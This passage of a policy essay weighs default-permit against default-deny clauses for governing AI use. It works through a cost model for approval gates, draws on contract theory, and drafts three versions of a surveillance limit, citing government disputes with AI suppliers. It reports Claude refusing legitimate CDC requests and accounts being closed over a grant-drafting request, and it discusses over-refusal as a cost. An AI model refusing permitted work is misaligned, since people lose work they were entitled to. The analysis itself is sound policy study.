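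These cases can't show how often sellers use gaps and exemptions, because choosing cases that are well known for going wrong creates selection bias. A chemist who read the Analogue Act and gave up leaves no court record, and neither does a food company that dropped an ingredient after its own panel raised doubts. Thousands of devices cleared by equivalence have worked well enough that nobody traced the chain of earlier devices behind their clearance.

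Successes of default-deny are especially hard to see because the harm never occurs. Thalidomide is an exception because other countries sold it, and it damaged some 10,000 babies there. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to clear the sedative in 1960 and 1961 because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The law then in force would have let the drug onto the US market automatically if the agency had not objected in time. If other countries had also kept it off the market, Kelsey's refusals might have looked like 14 months of needless delay.

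## How to choose a default and draft for unlisted cases

A drafter has to weigh harm against delay for uses nobody has described yet, without the hindsight that makes Frances Kelsey's decision to hold back thalidomide easy to judge. Simple arithmetic shows what the choice of default depends on.

### A cost comparison

Let *p* be the chance that an unlisted use is harmful, *H* the loss from allowing a harmful use, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a harmless one. Default-permit allows every harmful use, so its expected loss per case is *pH*. Outright denial, which is default-deny without an approval gate, refuses every harmless use, so its expected loss per case is (1 − *p*)*B*.

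An approval gate requires someone to review every case, which adds a loss of *r* per case. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they approve a share *a* of the harmful uses and refuse a share *f* of the harmless ones, the gate's average loss per case is *r* + *paH* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI contracts. *B* is 1, so every loss is a multiple of the benefit of a typical harmless use. The other values are *H* = 50, *r* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05.

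| Chance of harm (*p*) | Default-permit | Outright denial | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The gate has the lowest expected loss in both rows. With these numbers, that holds while *p* is between about 0.004 and 0.08. Below that range, harmful uses are too rare to justify reviewing everything. Above it, the reviewers' mistakes cause more loss than refusing everything would. Without a gate, denying becomes better than permitting once *p* exceeds about 0.02.

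The size of the harm matters just as much. If *H* is 5 instead of 50, the expected loss from default-permit is only 0.05 at *p* = 0.01, which is less than the loss from the review alone. Most uses of AI models are presumably like this, which is a good reason for usage policies to be default-permit in general.

At the other extreme, suppose that *H* is 5,000 and *p* is one in a thousand. The expected loss is then 5.00 under default-permit, 1.15 under the gate and 1.00 under outright denial. The gate's figure assumes that reviewers let through a fifth of the harmful uses; they would have to let through fewer than about 17% to beat a flat ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a flat ban for one use of this kind. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear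 weapon", with no exceptions.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The comparison treats *p* as fixed, but the wording of a rule can change it. When a rule blocks some ways of reaching a forbidden result but leaves others open, people who want that result switch to the open ones, as spice sellers did with each new molecule. If this raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.05, the expected loss rises fivefold under default-permit and about 2.6-fold under the gate. A drafter who estimates *p* from what customers did before the rule existed will probably underestimate it.

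People can also get a harmful use through the gate by describing it as harmless, which raises *a*. The supplier then has a record of the false application and can cut the customer off for it, but it has no such record for a customer who never applies. The formula assumes that every case reaches the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder called this condition complete mediation, and a written policy rarely achieves it.

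Averages also don't show whether a harm can be undone. A supplier can reverse a mistaken refusal next month, but it can't retrieve a million personal profiles once other agencies have copied them. The drafter could give irreversible harms a larger *H*, but the number would be a guess. It seems safer to start by refusing uses that could cause such harms and relax the rule as evidence comes in.

Finally, reviewers' own interests may bias their decisions. Suppose the reviewer works for a company that profits from each approval, and *a* rises to 0.9. The expected loss with the gate is then 0.60 at *p* = 0.01, which is worse than having no gate, and 2.40 at *p* = 0.05, which is only slightly better than having no gate. A reviewer who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful work may instead refuse half of the harmless uses, and the expected loss with the gate is then about 0.70 at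 *p* = 0.01.

### Deciding in advance or case by case

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, specifies what is required before people act. A standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves a court to decide afterwards what was careful. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to settle the answer in advance, while standards cost more to use, because each person has to predict the answer and each court has to decide it. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth its drafting cost when the same situation comes up often. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

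By this reasoning, a drafter shouldn't try to list every conceivable use of a model, because many are too rare to justify the work. But with a standard in Kaplow's sense, nobody decides exactly what is allowed until after people have acted, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm.

With an approval gate, a reviewer judges each unlisted use after the commitment is drafted but before the use begins. The reviewer considers one real proposal instead of imagining hundreds, and the customer gets an answer instead of having to guess. However, every request needs a review. If writing a new list entry takes 20 units of effort and reviewing a request takes 0.1, the entry saves effort after 200 similar requests. A supplier should therefore turn repeated decisions into published entries. OpenAI's plan to build up "case law" on national security uses could do this, but only if customers can see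 the decisions.

### Who decides what the contract omits

The economics paper *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes the specific rights a contract spells out from the *residual rights of control*, which cover everything it omits. In the paper's example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a set number of copies and then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to do one. The two can still strike a deal, but the printer can demand a larger share of the profit because it is free to refuse.

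Hart (2017) gives an example closer to public safety in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. A government's contract with a private prison company may cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but leave gaps on the quality of the guards. The company can then save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking the contract. If the government owned the prison, it could forbid this, but a private warden who keeps the savings has more reason to look for better methods. Hart concludes that the case for private prisons is weak where preventing violence matters most and stronger for places like halfway houses.

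For an AI model, the equivalent of the printing press is the system that runs it. Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control". By that definition, the Pentagon held most of the residual rights over Claude once Anthropic had handed over models that Anthropic could not monitor or switch off. OpenAI's cloud deployment should leave more of those rights with OpenAI, if it works as the company describes.

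Who interprets the clause therefore matters as much as the default. If a customer alone decides whether its use is on the list of permitted uses, it can read the list generously, and a default-deny clause will work much like a default-permit one. Who reviews the use also largely determines *a* and *f*, the error rates in the cost comparison.

The theory also helps explain why customers resist a supplier's veto. Grossman and Hart point out that the holder of residual rights can't commit to using them selectively, because nobody can specify those rights in advance. So when a supplier promises to intervene only in serious cases, the customer has to take that promise on trust. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, put the objection in political terms in February 2026, saying that letting one company set policies beyond what Congress has passed "is not democratic" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

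The 1986 model assumes that both parties can see what the contract omitted and that they renegotiate at no cost. These assumptions fit AI contracts badly. A supplier often can't see what a military customer is doing, and the people under surveillance have no part in the negotiation, so a bad allocation of residual rights probably does more damage in AI contracts than in the model. Hart has also come to doubt the theory's foundations. Fully rational parties could make ownership unnecessary by writing elaborate mechanisms into their contracts, such as fines for false claims about costs. Hart knows of no contract that uses such mechanisms, and infers that people aren't fully rational. His doubts weaken the formal proof more than the practical point, because real contracts have gaps and someone fills them.

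### Objections to default-deny

Default-deny rules block legitimate work, as when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic and its partners then enabled uses that suited the agency's "mission and expertise", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. Tailoring permissions to a known customer solves the problem for a federal agency that can get the supplier's attention, but a small laboratory might give up.

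Some wrongful refusals are harder to fix because even experts can't be sure they are wrongful. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a researcher who asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make the virus more harmful. Anthropic blocked the request. According to Common Dreams, the company said it had found no concrete instance of a scientist attempting to misuse its technology, but had closed the accounts to be safe. That caution is defensible if *H* is large enough. But the researchers lost their accounts, and they should at least be able to appeal to someone who knows the field.

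Review can also be slow. In the illustrative example, the gate beats default-permit at *p* = 0.01 until *r* reaches about 0.35, when delay and paperwork use up about a third of the value of a harmless use. For an engineer who needs to test a software patch tonight, the loss from waiting would soon exceed that limit. Deadlines help, but the drafter must then specify what happens when a reviewer misses one. If silence counts as approval, as it did under the drug law of Kelsey's day, the rule becomes default-permit when reviewers are overwhelmed. Treating silence as refusal avoids this, but applicants are then refused because of the backlog.

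More staff would be better than either default, but legislators don't always provide them. The Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

A third complaint is that officials can abuse their discretion. In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) traces the government's June action against Anthropic's newest models to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House issued a 90-minute ultimatum before the Commerce Department forced the models offline.

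Jassy may have been reporting a real danger. But if a phone call can start such a process, and the company has an hour and a half to respond, other executives will learn to do the same. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would reduce the risk. Default-permit drafting wouldn't remove it, because the export rules behind the June letter are already default-permit, but their catch-all clauses give officials discretion. OpenAI's right to refuse customers who have broken no rule raises the same concern.

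The objection about competition is the hardest to answer. If a refused customer can buy the same service from a laxer rival, the refusal prevents little harm. If nine in ten refused customers, harmful and harmless alike, do so, the gate's expected loss is about 0.56 at *p* = 0.01, compared with 0.50 for default-permit, and its advantage at *p* = 0.05 nearly disappears (2.40 against 2.50). The Pentagon was close to this situation in 2026, since other suppliers were willing to accept its terms. A company may still refuse because it doesn't want to take part, but it shouldn't count the harm as prevented. Better drafting by one supplier can't solve this problem, though a law that binds all suppliers could, at least within one country.

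### One surveillance limit drafted three ways

Suppose that a state government buys access to a model for all its departments, and the supplier wants to stop them from using it to spy on residents. The supplier could list what it forbids:

> The customer may use the model for any lawful purpose except to read private messages without a court order, to identify strangers by their faces, or to locate a phone through its network without the owner's consent or a court order.

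It could instead list what it allows:

> The customer may use the model on images of people, or records about them, to summarise material the customer holds under a court order, to check job applicants who have agreed in writing, or to detect intrusions into the customer's own computers. The customer may not use the model on such images or records for any other purpose.

Or it could ban a purpose, list some exceptions and add an approval gate:

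> The customer may not use the model to find out or predict where identifiable people go, what they believe, whom they meet or how they behave in private. This ban applies whatever the source of the data, and even if the law allows the use. The customer may still summarise material it holds under a court order, check job applicants who have agreed in writing, and detect intrusions into its own computers. The reviewer may approve other uses in writing before they begin. If a life is in danger, the customer may begin at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours. The reviewer decides whether a doubtful use falls under the ban.

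The table runs four uses through each clause.

| Use | List of bans | List of permissions | Purpose ban with list and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police summarise emails seized under a court order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Police rank residents by how likely they are to protest, using location and browsing records bought from brokers | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the reviewer approves |
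| Rescuers locate the phones of people trapped by a flood | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed at once, with an application within 24 hours |
| Transport planners count pedestrians in street-camera footage | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The list of bans gives the wrong result for two uses. It doesn't cover the protest ranking, because police bought the records instead of reading messages or locating phones through a network. This gap is realistic, since US agencies can legally buy most data of this kind. The list also blocks the rescue, because the drafter wrote the entry on phones with stalkers and police in mind. A default-permit text can therefore block useful work too if its entries are broad.

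The list of permissions blocks the ranking, but it also blocks the rescuers. It applies to the transport planners too, because their footage shows people. A narrower scope would allow the planners' work, but also other uses of camera footage that the supplier might want to stop.

The purpose ban gives sensible results for all four uses, though it might do worse on a different set. Its weakness, shared with the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, is that purposes are hard to see. Police who want the ranking could say they are estimating crowd sizes to plan their shifts. The ban covers a list of names but not an estimate of how many people will come, so the reviewer should check what the model produces as well as what the applicant wrote. Reviewers also need to watch the emergency exception, because people tend to stretch exemptions, as sellers did in drug and food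 law. The 24-hour limit means someone sees each attempt within about a day.

The words "even if the law allows the use" are important because, without them, the customer could argue that the ban only repeats existing law. The supplier should also refuse any general override, such as a right to depart from the ban when "operationally necessary". Anthropic made a complaint of this kind about the Pentagon's last offer before the February deadline, saying the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", as quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

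### Notice, expiry dates and independent interpreters

The least burdensome addition is a notice duty, which requires the customer to tell the supplier when it starts an unlisted use but not to wait for an answer. Suppose that a notice adds 0.02 to the expected loss and lets the supplier stop a harmful use after half the damage. The expected loss under default-permit with notice is then 0.27 at *p* = 0.01, almost as low as under the gate. At *p* = 0.05 it is 1.27, about twice as high as under the gate. Notice also does little to limit harm that happens all at once, so it suits uses that are rarely harmful and whose harm builds up slowly.

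Suppliers also owe customers notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course after a backlash in June over unannounced restrictions in its Fable 5 model. Anthropic said the restrictions didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Even if that's true, a customer who doesn't know a restriction exists can't ask for an exception, and will probably blame the model or their own prompt.

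A drafter can also make uninformative notices harder to send by specifying what a notice must include and providing that an incomplete one doesn't count. Before Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a statute required him to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he sent six identical notices, none of which discussed any such measure. The Senate committee's draft would also create a repository of military AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records like these would give drafters some evidence about *p*, which they now mostly guess.

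Expiry dates belong on permissions and approvals, while bans work better with a scheduled review that leaves them in force until someone decides otherwise. When a permission expires in a default-deny text, the use becomes forbidden again and the customer has to justify it afresh, but when a ban expires in a default-permit text, the use becomes allowed, even if only the date has changed. A scheduled review suits a ban that rests on a model's unreliability, such as Anthropic's on lethal autonomous weapons, because the parties could agree in advance on the tests a model must pass before the ban lifts. Renewing a permission or approval requires another review, so short expiry dates make sense only for uses that could do serious harm.

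An independent interpreter is the most expensive of the additions and probably the most valuable where *H* is high. In the clause above, "the reviewer" could be a supplier's employee, a government official or a panel that both sides appoint. In the supply-chain dispute, Michael wrote the risk assessment of a company he was negotiating with, which shows what can happen without independence. A useful interpreter would need security clearance, access to records of how the customer uses the model, and a fixed term that neither party can cut short alone. It would also have to rule before the use begins, because contract remedies tend to come months later and take the form of money.

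A panel wouldn't fully satisfy Michael, who objected to private limits beyond those set by law. An inspector general inside the government would come closer, but a president can dismiss one. A joint panel would be better protected from dismissal but less accountable to voters. Whichever the parties choose, they must still specify what the customer may do while the interpreter is deciding. The customer should wait if acting could cause irreversible harm.
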